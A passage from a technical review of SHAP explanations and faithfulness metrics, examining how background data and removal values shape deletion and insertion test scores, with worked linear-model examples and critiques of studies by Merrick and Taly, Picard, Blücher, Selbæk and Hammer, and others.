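The confidence intervals extend at most 0.0007 on either side, so noise can't account for the differences. Merrick and Taly say that the comparison with all applicants would mislead a reader into thinking the last three features didn't matter to the rejection. That is true of a reader who wants to know how the applicant fell short of those who got a loan, as most rejected applicants would. But the zeros correctly show that these features hardly distinguish the applicant from applicants in general.

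No background is neutral, not even a row of zeros. Zeros seem natural for a model that computes a sum, because adding zero changes nothing, but Geada and colleagues point out that one has to know how the model works to choose them. In a loan model, a row of zeros would describe an applicant aged zero with no income. If one of the features were a temperature, its SHAP value would depend on whether the data used Celsius or Fahrenheit, because zero is a different temperature on each scale.

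A background that gives every possible value equal weight isn't neutral either. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. With values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, capital gains had a SHAP value of −0.79, far larger in magnitude than any other feature's. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of people in the data. With people from the data as the background, the value was −0.03.

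Two backgrounds with the same average prediction can also give different explanations. Hentschel proposes a standard background of real rows whose predictions are close to the average. In the model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, the average prediction is 2 for both those rows and the whole population, so an input's SHAP values have the same total with either background. For the input (1, 0), whose output is 0, the population gives SHAP values of −2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The rows near the average have higher values of x₂, and Hentschel's published averages imply SHAP values of about −1.44 and −0.56 for them, so x₂ receives more than a quarter of the total instead of none.

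Geada and colleagues found the same contrast between population and sample when they explained a random forest's predictions of California house prices. The SHAP values were very similar whether the background data were random samples of the training data, cluster centres or all 16,512 training rows. Nearly all the values became positive when the background data were instead artificial cases with predictions close to the lowest price in the data. Lee and colleagues likewise consider the effect of choosing between the training data and the full dataset negligible if the two have similar distributions.

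Changing the share of deaths in the background data changes the population that each prediction is compared with, which can be mistaken for a reduction in noise. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) also predicted deaths from the MIMIC-III data. They raised the share of deaths in the background from 8.8% to 50%. The ranking of the measurements changed somewhat, and 11 of the 14 points that had not fitted the general trends in the SHAP plots disappeared. They concluded that the original imbalance had added noise to the explanations.

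But the balanced background compares each patient with a much sicker group. In a linear model, this would change the SHAP value of age by the same amount for every patient, so it could not move an outlying point closer to the others. The points must have moved for some other reason, such as interactions in the network or chance differences between the two samples. The design has only one background at each death rate, so it can't separate these causes.

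In *Context-aware SHAP for responsible feature selection*, Vellaichamy, Sharma and colleagues (2024) choose the background data to suit the question. To look for bias against women, for example, they explain the predictions for women with men as the background, which fits the question better than a background of all applicants would.

Their illustration of why the background matters is less convincing. A classifier needs only the first of two features, but they report that SHAP ranks the second one higher when all the data serve as the background. The two importance scores are 0 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so they differ only by rounding error. They describe the scores as averages of absolute SHAP values, but such an average could not be zero for a feature that separates the classes. Signed values would average to zero for every feature if the explained rows were also the background, because each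 pair of rows is compared in both directions and the differences cancel out.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who controls the background data can also select it to make a model look fairer than it is.

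## How the same choices distort deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test may not settle doubts about an explanation's background data, because the evaluator has to choose a removal value for every feature, which is the same decision as choosing background data for SHAP. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as different ways of simulating the removal of features. Deletion and insertion tests also simulate removal, so an explanation can score better merely because its method replaces removed features in the same way as the test.

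### The assumption that SHAP and the tests share

After a deletion test has replaced every feature outside a coalition S with removal values r, the evaluator records the model's output, f(xₛ, r₋ₛ). This output equals v(S) for marginal SHAP with r as the only background row. The test measures v along one path from the full coalition to the empty one, while a feature's SHAP value averages the change in v from removing that feature over all such paths. If the evaluator instead draws the removed features from their distribution given the remaining ones, the test uses the value function of conditional SHAP.

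For a linear model, f(x) = c + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, we can prove that the shared assumption decides the winner. Removing feature i lowers the prediction by

Δᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

whatever else has already gone. Number the features in the order in which the test removes them. The drop Δ₁ then affects all d predictions after the starting one, Δ₂ affects d − 1 of them, and Δ_d affects only the last. The average over all d + 1 predictions is

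f(x) − ( d × Δ₁ + (d − 1) × Δ₂ + … + 1 × Δ_d ) / (d + 1)

If a feature with a smaller drop is removed just before one with a larger drop, swapping them lowers this average. The average is therefore lowest when features are removed in order from largest drop to smallest. The marginal SHAP value of feature i is wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the feature's average in the background data. If the removal values equal these averages, each feature's SHAP value equals its drop, so no ranking gets a better deletion score than ranking by SHAP value.

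The proof uses signed SHAP values. Many importance plots instead rank features by absolute value. That ranking can score worse than others even when SHAP and the test use the same removal values, because removing a feature with a large negative SHAP value raises the prediction.

Take f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 2), with two backgrounds, A = (0, 0) and B = (2.5, 0). The SHAP values are 3 and 2 with A, so x₁ ranks first, but 0.5 and 2 with B, so x₂ ranks first. The table gives the prediction before any removal, after one removal and after both, followed by the average of the three (lower is better).

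| Ranking | Removal values A | Average | Removal values B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From SHAP with A (x₁ first) | 5, 2, 0 | 2.33 | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 4.0 |
| From SHAP with B (x₂ first) | 5, 3, 0 | 2.67 | 5, 3, 2.5 | 3.5 |

Each explanation scores better than the other on the test that uses its own background. Two evaluators could therefore publish opposite conclusions about which explanation is more faithful, even though both explanations are exact and the model is very simple.

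The insertion test wouldn't break the tie, because in a model without interactions, the deletion and insertion predictions for the same ranking add up to f(x) + f(r) at every step. A ranking that is best on one test is therefore best on the other. Faithfulness correlation fails in the same way. If we remove one feature at a time with removal values B, the prediction drops by 0.5 for one and 2 for the other. The correlation is 1 for the SHAP values from B and −1 for those from A (with only two points, it has to be 1 or −1).

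A mismatch doesn't always matter. Changing from m to r changes each feature's drop by wᵢ × (mᵢ − rᵢ), and two features swap ranks only if these changes differ by more than their SHAP values do. In the example, replacing A with B lowers the drop for x₁ by 2.5 and doesn't change the drop for x₂, which is enough to reverse their order because their SHAP values differ by only 1. In Merrick and Taly's example of a rejected loan applicant, recently opened accounts and address ranked first and second with both backgrounds. A test that removed only those two features would give both explanations the same score, even though they differ on whether income mattered.

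Analysts can easily match the two by accident. They often standardize their data, which gives every feature an average of zero in the training set, so removing a feature by setting it to zero replaces it with its training average. For a linear model, this guarantees that SHAP with the full training set as its background gets the best possible score. The test can still reveal a computing error, because a ranking with a lower score can't come from exact SHAP values for that background, but it can't show whether the background was a good choice.

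### Models with interactions

With only two features, SHAP's ranking gets the best possible deletion score for any model if SHAP and the deletion test use the same removal values. This is because φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2}), so removing the feature with the larger SHAP value first leaves the lower prediction.

The guarantee fails with three features. For f = 10·x₁·x₂ + 6·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with zeros as both background and removal values, the SHAP values are 5, 5 and 6.

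| Order | Deletion | Average (lower is better) | Insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁, x₂ (SHAP) | 16, 10, 0, 0 | 6.5 | 0, 6, 6, 16 | 7.0 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 16, 6, 0, 0 | 5.5 | 0, 0, 6, 16 | 5.5 |

Removing x₁ first eliminates the product's whole contribution at once, so that order scores better on the deletion test. But inserting x₁ first has no effect until x₂ is also inserted, so the SHAP order scores better on the insertion test. The best order for deletion here is among the worst for insertion.

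Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) prove more generally, in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, that ranking features by Shapley values is optimal for additive models and for any increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression. The linear example therefore applies in much the same way to credit scorers who use logistic regression. For models with other interactions, the Shapley ranking may not be optimal.

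Hama and colleagues also compared six attribution methods on Bangalore house prices and particle physics data, and KernelSHAP did best overall. If KernelSHAP's background was the same reference input that the test used, that match could account for some of its lead over methods that use no reference, such as plain gradients.

They call the reference input a "crucial choice" and give an example of two tests that disagree without either being wrong. An image may differ in only a few pixels from another image that the classifier labels differently. A deletion test that uses the other image as the reference shows that changing those few pixels is enough to change the label. An insertion test that starts from a blurred image may show that the classification depends on many pixels. The two tests measure different things, much as SHAP values computed against different populations do.

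### Eleven removal values on one network

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored over 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the deletion test with eleven removal values, including black pixels, the average colour of the dataset, random noise, and pixels shuffled from elsewhere in the image. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one removal value to another. The results are plotted without a statistic for the amount of change, so it is hard to say how often one good method overtook another and how often the changes were among methods with nearly equal scores.

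Picard and colleagues use two propositions about linear models to explain the problem. According to one, ranking features by wᵢxᵢ gives the best deletion score when removed features are set to zero. Four of the methods produce this ranking for a linear model: Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) and RISE (which averages predictions over random masks). This is the proof above with r = 0, and the four methods get the best score because they also measure each feature's contribution relative to zero. Marginal SHAP with a background of zeros would get the same score.

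The other proposition is that Saliency and SmoothGrad, which rank the features of a linear model by their weights alone, are the best methods when a feature is removed by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it. The proposition has the order backwards. The noise averages ½, so adding it to feature i changes the expected prediction by ½wᵢ, which is an increase when the weight is positive. Starting with the smallest weights therefore gives the lowest deletion score, and ranking from the largest weight down gives the worst score possible.

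The conclusion that the best ranking depends on the removal method still holds, because wᵢ and wᵢxᵢ usually put features in different orders. But the proposition doesn't describe the experiments with uniform noise, which replaced pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. For a linear model, the expected drop from replacement is wᵢ × (xᵢ − ½). Marginal SHAP with a background that averages ½ then gives the best ranking, which generally differs from those of Saliency and Input × Gradient.

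Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a reason to trust the insertion rankings. They measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it. Their explanation is that an insertion test starts from an image consisting entirely of removal values, so it favors whichever method produces images close to the training data fastest, regardless of the removal value.

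The 80% figure supports this plausible explanation less than it seems to. It appears for both tests, apparently because it is the chosen cut-off for marking where most of the score comes from. More importantly, the steps that contribute most to a score needn't be the ones that separate the methods. In the linear example with removal values A, the unaltered input contributes 5 of the 7 points in the better ranking's total and the same 5 points to the other ranking's total. The whole difference comes from the input with one feature removed, so a deletion score can come mostly from realistic inputs while the comparison depends on unrealistic ones.

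The gap in stability between insertion and deletion rankings must come from interactions between pixels, because in an additive network both rankings would change with the removal value in exactly the same way. The gap was smaller on a vision transformer, a more recent type of image classifier, where insertion rankings were also somewhat unstable and deletion rankings were as unreliable as before.

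None of the existing removal values was satisfactory. Picard and colleagues wanted a value that removes information without making the image look strange to the network, and found that the values that did better on one count did worse on the other. The network even assigned confident labels to images that consisted of nothing but removal values. (They go on to propose a removal value computed separately for each network.)

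Filling the gap with realistic content can also distort the test, because it can restore the evidence that was deleted. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, and a deletion test removes the snow. A generative model that fills the hole based on the rest of the picture would put snow back. The prediction would hardly change, and an explanation that correctly highlighted the snow would get a bad score. Conditional SHAP has a similar problem, since what remains of the input can reveal what is missing.

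### The off-manifold objection

The usual objection to removal tests is that nobody can tell whether the prediction fell because the model lost information or because the altered input looked unlike anything in its training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds random masks to a comparison of attribution methods and finds that both causes contribute to the decline. Replacing isolated pixels disturbs a network even if those pixels carried no useful information.

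Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this objection is too weak. For one particular trained model, they say, replacing the features clearly caused the change in prediction. Asking what the model would have predicted if its training data had included such inputs is asking about a different model.

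Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the model's output depends heavily on things nobody intended to explain, such as its random starting weights. They give the example of a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To remove the word, the evaluator replaces it with a mask token, which was not in the classifier's training data for this task. Every importance score is then based on comparing the prediction for a word with the prediction for the mask, which the training examples did nothing to determine. A test score calculated from the prediction for the mask has the same problem.

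For each dataset, Hase and colleagues trained ten text classifiers on ordinary texts and ten more on both ordinary texts and texts with most of the words removed. They scored explanations of all the models by how much a model's confidence fell when the words marked as important were removed (higher is better), and by how much it fell when only those words were kept (lower is better). When they chose explanations by random search, the removal scores were lower on every dataset for the models that had also trained on texts with words removed, by up to 24 points out of 100.

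The ranking of the methods could also change. On SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the Anchors method beat LIME by 11.9 to 20.0 on the test that keeps only the important words. For the models trained on incomplete texts, LIME won by 27.1 to 31.0. The experiment shows that scores depend on whether the model was trained on such inputs. It doesn't measure how much of a score is due to the random starting weights, and because the two kinds of model differ, their explanations may also differ in quality.

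A removal value that looks natural to people isn't always the safest. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words and measured how much each reduced accuracy. Averaging over likely replacement words from a language model regularly left accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best method did. The researchers take lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are further from the training data. A simpler reason may be that a plausible new word can change the meaning of the sentence and therefore the correct answer.

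For SHAP, the off-manifold objection also means that if the test and the explanation use the same unrealistic inputs, the test can't detect that the explanation depends on them. In the earlier example, the marginal SHAP values at the input (2, 1.5) were (2, 0) for f = x₁ and about (6.6, −4.6) for the version that adds 100 when x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 3. Suppose a deletion test also draws its removal values from the background data and averages the predictions.

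| Model | x₁ removed first | Average | x₂ removed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 2, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.3 |
| With the extra 100 | 2, 6.7, 0 | 2.9 | 2, 17.9, 0 | 6.6 |

The SHAP ranking puts x₁ first for both models and wins both times, by about 0.7 without the extra 100 and about 3.7 with it. An evaluator would see a clearer win for SHAP, but all of the improvement comes from inputs that real data would almost never contain. The score is correct for the function but doesn't show how the model treats realistic cases.

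### Forty set-ups and too many rankings

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked the same attribution methods, plus a random order, in 40 set-ups that combined five ways of filling in removed image patches, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet50. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first, which goes through the same images as an insertion test, produced 23.

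The set-up can change which method comes out on top. In an illustrative comparison of three methods, Integrated Gradients ranked highest when the most important patches were removed first and replaced with patches from random training images, but lowest when a diffusion model filled the gaps with realistic content instead. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone promoting a method could choose the set-up in which it does best.

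They measured how disruptive each set-up was by removing patches at random and tracking the network's confidence in its original answer. The choice of what to fill the removed patches with affected confidence more than patch size, patch shape or the network did. With the most disruptive set-ups, a random order consistently beat established attribution methods, which suggests that those tests measured something other than faithfulness. The least disruptive set-ups all produced the same ranking of methods when the most important patches were removed first.

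Patches from random training images were among the disruptive fill-ins, even though each came from a real photograph. Blücher and colleagues think the network's predictions suffered because the new content contradicted the original. These patched photographs are the image version of the mixed inputs that marginal SHAP creates. One version of ResNet50 lost confidence quickly when grey patches of average colour covered the image, while another with the same architecture but different training had learned to ignore them. A removal value that works for one model can therefore also fail for another.

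Blücher and colleagues also tested whether Shapley values score better when their fill-in matches the test's. They computed Shapley values for 25 patches per image with four different fill-ins, then tested each version with all four, using two scores. The matching version came first in six of the eight comparisons and trailed by less than 0.002 in the other two. On a score that combines both orders of removal, Shapley values reached 0.47 with a matching fill-in and 0.40 with the worst mismatch, while LRP, the best method that doesn't remove features, reached 0.35.

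They find this reassuring because even mismatched Shapley values beat the alternatives in that comparison. But when the diffusion model filled the gaps and only the removal of the most important patches counted, Shapley values based on the average colour scored 0.20 and LRP scored 0.21. The advantage of matching is small compared with the difference between a good method and a poor one, but it can determine which of two good methods scores better.

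Picard and colleagues agree that rankings depend on the removal value but dispute how much instability remains with the combined score. When they calculated the score for 12 methods and 10 removal values, the rankings still changed. They think Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because the earlier study hadn't tried removal values that destroy a lot of information. That may be right, but comparing more methods also creates more chances for near-ties to change places, and the original 40 set-ups also produced seven different rankings with the combined score.

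### From images to tables

The proof for linear models also applies to tabular data, since nothing in it refers to pixels. Boosted trees, the most common models in earlier examples, have no such guarantee. But the test still runs the model on the same kind of mixed inputs as marginal SHAP, so a good score can't rule out that the explanation depends on unrealistic combinations.

The numbers from image and text experiments are much less likely to carry over to tabular data. A grey patch or a mask token may be unlike anything in the training data, but a removal value taken from another row of a table always occurs in that column. Only its combination with the row's other values can be unrealistic, and how often that happens depends on how the columns are related.

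Replacing removed features with their averages is riskier in a table with yes-or-no columns. If 30% of applicants own a home, the column's average is 0.3, a value no applicant has. A tree that splits at 0.5 treats 0.3 as a "no", so removing the feature changes nothing for renters but makes the tree treat owners as renters. If four equally common job types each have a column, replacing all four with their average of 0.25 makes the tree treat the applicant as having no job type.

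Hama and colleagues note that in regression on tabular data, the prediction can rise and fall repeatedly as features change, and the input and the reference may have almost the same prediction. They therefore prefer to measure the area between the prediction curve and a straight line joining its two ends. In an additive model, a random ranking then scores zero on average, which makes it easier to see whether a method does better than chance. This correction doesn't determine which reference input to use.

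The disagreement about whether suppressor variables deserve credit also affects removal tests. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that in a linear model with two correlated features, removing a suppressor by setting its weight to zero makes the model perform worse, so the suppressor is rated as important. The paper suggests treating such tests as explanation methods in their own right, which is consistent with the linear proof about SHAP.

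Hase and colleagues cite earlier work that compared ways of filling in missing features in tabular data, but that work was about producing explanations and made no recommendation for testing them. Their own experiments used only text, and the two audits of removal values used only images. None of these three studies measured how often changing the removal values would change which SHAP explanation of the same tabular model scored best.

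## Do faithfulness scores track explanation quality or usefulness?

If removal values can decide which explanation scores best on a deletion test, evaluators need independent evidence that a better score means a better explanation. Two studies provide some. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations and checked which scores got worse. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared deletion and insertion scores with the decisions of 37 people who reviewed cases using SHAP explanations.

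### Rebuilding a model's predictions

An explanation of how a model uses its features should let someone work out the model's predictions for new inputs, and Selbæk and Hammer turn this idea into a test. The test is difficult to apply to SHAP because each set of SHAP values describes only one input. Selbæk and Hammer warn against averaging the SHAP totals of nearby training rows to get around this. Each total is just the row's prediction minus the average prediction, so made-up SHAP values with the same totals would give the same answer.

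They instead build a curve for each feature. They compute SHAP values for a sample of training rows, sort the rows into 20 bins by the feature's value, average its SHAP values within each bin, and join the averages with straight lines. To predict for a new input, they read off each curve cᵢ at the input's value and add the results to the average prediction:

g(x) = φ₀ + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_d(x_d)

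The score is the R² between g and the model's predictions on rows not used to produce the explanation. An R² of 1 means g matches these predictions exactly, 0 means it does no better than always predicting their average, and a negative value means it does worse.

They tested three other methods the same way. LIME fits a simple linear model around each input, so its results also need smoothing into curves. Partial dependence plots (PDP) are already curves. They show the model's average output when every background row is given the same value of one feature, which is the marginal value function with only that feature known. Accumulated local effects (ALE) also produce curves. They add up the effects of small changes to rows that already have similar values, so they mostly avoid off-manifold inputs.

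Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP had an average R² of 0.798, ALE 0.713, PDP 0.702 and LIME 0.540. SHAP scored higher than PDP on 12 of the 13 datasets. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, the R² for SHAP fell to −0.416, so the score depends on what the explanation contains.

There were also nine synthetic designs, five with independent features. On all five, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP, by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, no sum of one-feature curves can get closer to the model than the PDP curves. In that case, averaging a feature's marginal SHAP values over all rows with the same value of that feature gives its PDP curve exactly. The gap is therefore probably noise from the sampling and binning.

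They excluded one real dataset because one model's PDP curves did far worse than a constant and dominated the averages. Including it would probably have increased SHAP's lead. But the lead is smaller when the goal is to predict real outcomes instead of the model's output. On the classification datasets, the rebuilt predictors reached an AUC of 0.895 for SHAP and 0.890 for PDP, compared with 0.917 for the original models and 0.883 for a linear model fitted to the raw features.

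### Does smoothing favour SHAP?

Averaging SHAP values within bins can add information that the SHAP values don't contain. For example, if f = x₁·x₂ and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the average output is 0.8. Marginal SHAP divides the difference between the output and this average equally, so each feature gets ½ × (x₁·x₂ − 0.8). Among rows with the same x₁, the average of x₂ is 0.8·x₁, so the average SHAP value of x₁ is 0.4 × (x₁² − 1). At the input (2, 1.5), where the model's output is 3, the rebuilt predictions are as follows.

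| Curves from | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Prediction at (2, 1.5) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Smoothed SHAP values | 0.4 × (x₁² − 1) | 0.4 × (x₂² − 1) | 2.5 | 0.92 |

If the features were independent, the same function would give flat SHAP curves too, and both methods would have an R² of 0. With correlated features, SHAP's score rises to 0.92 because the smoothing lets each curve use the correlation, which marginal SHAP ignores when it fills in missing values.

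Selbæk and Hammer anticipated this problem. As a control, they smoothed the model's own predictions in the same way, without any attributions, and added up the resulting curves. Each curve includes the effects of everything correlated with its feature, so the sum counts the same effects several times. To correct for this, they fitted a coefficient to each curve, and did the same for the curves from the explanations. The control had an R² of 0.781, compared with 0.805 for PDP and 0.823 for SHAP. They conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from its attributions.

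The control shows that smoothing alone can't match the fitted SHAP curves. But fitting coefficients reduced SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018, so about four fifths of the lead came from the size of the curves, which a coefficient can correct, and not from their shape. Because Selbæk and Hammer ran the control only with fitted coefficients, it can't show whether smoothing caused that larger part of the lead.

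They could have run a control without fitting. It would take the difference between each training row's prediction and the average prediction, split it equally among the features regardless of how the model uses them, and smooth the shares into a curve for each feature. In the product example, this gives exactly the SHAP curves and an R² of 0.92. On real data the two sets of curves would usually differ, and the gap in R² would show how much SHAP's way of dividing the credit contributes to its R².

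On the two tree-based model types, TreeSHAP's interventional and path-dependent settings had almost the same R², differing by 0.0004 without fitted coefficients and by 0.0003 with them. This seems hard to reconcile with the employee data, where the same two settings shared only two of their top ten features.

However, two explanations can credit different features and still rebuild the predictions equally well. In the earlier example f = x₁, where x₁ has a correlation of 0.8 with the unused x₂, conditional SHAP gives x₁ a curve of 0.68·x₁ and x₂ a curve of 0.4·x₂. The sum of these curves still has an R² of 0.94, and fitting coefficients raises it to 1, the same as for marginal SHAP. Crediting a proxy barely lowers the score because the proxy does help predict the output. Someone auditing a lender's model to see which fields it uses could learn very little from a high score.

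### Scores for damaged explanations

To test other scores, Selbæk and Hammer needed pairs of explanations with a known order of quality. They added random noise to the curves from each of the four explanation methods, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own. In another version, they shuffled the values along each curve, so the effects kept their sizes but belonged to the wrong feature values. They then counted how often each score ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, which guessing would do half the time.

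| Score | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| R² of rebuilt predictions | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

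Faithfulness correlation did best, although its lead over the rebuilt predictions could be due to chance, and Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their own score is better. They computed faithfulness correlation by replacing random sets of 30% of the features with their training averages.

Sparseness and complexity measure how far an explanation concentrates its credit on a few features. Evaluators often report them alongside faithfulness scores, though neither is meant to measure faithfulness. If two features each deserve a credit of 2, noise might change their credits to 3 and 1, making the explanation more concentrated but less accurate. In this experiment, assuming that a more concentrated explanation was better would have been wrong about two thirds of the time.

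Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It probably did well here because noise and shuffling both make the curves jagged. An explanation that gave every input the same values would be perfectly stable and might describe the model very badly, but the experiment didn't degrade explanations in that way.

Infidelity gave the shuffled explanation the better score in nearly two thirds of cases. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the metric mostly testing the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. That would explain why infidelity can't detect shuffling, but not why it does worse than chance.

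A likely cause is a mismatch of units, since SHAP values must be converted to scores per unit of the feature before infidelity is computed. Selbæk and Hammer list the settings for every score but mention no such conversion. Suppose f = x with x standard normal. The right score per unit is 1 everywhere, but the SHAP value is x. Without conversion, infidelity is proportional to the average of (x − 1)², which is 2. Shuffling the SHAP values leaves this average at 2, so infidelity doesn't change. Adding noise raises the average, while replacing every SHAP value with 0 lowers it to 1, which is a better score than the exact SHAP values get.

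The mismatch can also make shuffling look like an improvement. If the output rises with x but levels off, the SHAP values are largest where the slope is smallest, so pairing each SHAP value with its own input gives worse infidelity than random pairing. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average would fix the linear example completely. The 34.7% may result from using infidelity on unconverted values. It is still a useful warning, since evaluators can easily make the same mistake.

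Infidelity may be unusual in other settings too. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that process documents, found that two faithfulness scores did not correlate with the others. One of the two appears to be infidelity.

Detecting heavy damage is much easier than choosing between two reasonable explanations. Faithfulness correlation and the R² of rebuilt predictions both detected damage almost every time, but they often ranked the intact explanations differently. When Selbæk and Hammer used each score to rank the four intact methods for the same model and data, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged only 0.45. None of the damaged versions moved credit to a proxy or used different background data, which are biases that SHAP users worry about, so the 98% doesn't show that faithfulness correlation would detect either.

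Faithfulness scores can disagree without any of them being wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that infidelity and two removal tests can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One removal test deletes the features marked as important, and the other keeps only those. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone decides which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. In their view, evaluators have to justify these choices based on the setting. For example, a US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant the principal reasons, so an evaluation of those reasons should start from what the applicant is entitled to learn. This is a good argument for choosing a score before seeing the results,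 but it doesn't justify using a score that ranks an explanation known to be damaged above an intact one.

### Whether the scores predict what people do with explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked whether the choice among eight versions of SHAP affects people who use the explanations. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on each of five datasets (maternal health, German Credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud). The 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and 25 already knew about Shapley values.

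For each case, participants could see the model's risk score and the applicant's or customer's data. Most reviews also included an explanation, made up of a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values and short sentences generated from them. The version of SHAP varied at random. Participants then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether any explanation they saw was clear or confusing.

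The table shows the deletion and insertion scores alongside the effects on people. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and clarity to the average explanation.

| Missing features filled in with | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
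| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Background rows (marginal) | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each column drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Rows similar to the input (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual cases | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
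| Rows with a chosen model output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Each of the nine conditions had about 415 reviews, if they were evenly spread. For the version with zeros, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If participants were right in 70% of cases without an explanation, the interval would correspond to 62% to 78% with one.

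The effects on clarity and confidence were easier to detect. SHAP with zeros had the best deletion score, but participants found it the most confusing. The version that uses rows with a chosen model output had the best insertion score and was the second most confusing. Participants found the version that draws each column separately the clearest, although it creates more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal SHAP because it also breaks the dependence among the missing features.

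Eight versions are too few to establish a correlation, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also analysed individual cases. After controlling for case difficulty and participant experience, they found no positive association between the standard scores and either clarity or confidence. Confidence was lower when explanations concentrated the credit on fewer features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

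Confidence rose most with averages, conditional SHAP and counterfactual cases. These increases are too large to be chance, even allowing for eight comparisons. The researchers see a serious risk of automation bias, which means relying on a system's output when one should question it. This is plausible because participants were much less accurate when the model's score was wrong. Higher confidence with no measurable change in accuracy is some evidence of automation bias, but demonstrating it would require showing that explanations made people accept wrong scores more often.

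To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each version's SHAP values. They say the approximation was accurate enough for any differences to reflect the versions themselves, but that is doubtful for two of the three versions that raised confidence most. The network and a long KernelSHAP run agreed on the most important feature only 63% of the time for conditional SHAP and 53% for counterfactual cases, compared with 90% for zeros. This makes the rise in confidence more worrying, because explanations from the first two versions often named the wrong feature as most important, even by their own definition.

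Earlier user studies gave similar results. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) summarizes experiments in which popular general-purpose explanations did not improve people's performance on the tasks that had motivated the explanations. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), participants classified images using heatmaps, and their accuracy correlated poorly (at most 0.22) with three automatic scores for the heatmaps. Those scores measure whether a heatmap highlights the right object, so the result is more about usefulness than faithfulness.

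### Which removal value the deletion test used

SHAP with zeros may have won the deletion test because the test also replaced removed features with zeros. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues don't state which removal values they used. For the deletion score, they cite Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, who removed pixels by blurring them. Blurring has no equivalent for a row of loan data, so the citation doesn't settle the question. (Even with images, the amount of blur mattered. Strong blurring lowered the scores of all the methods, and Perez and colleagues tuned it separately for each task.)

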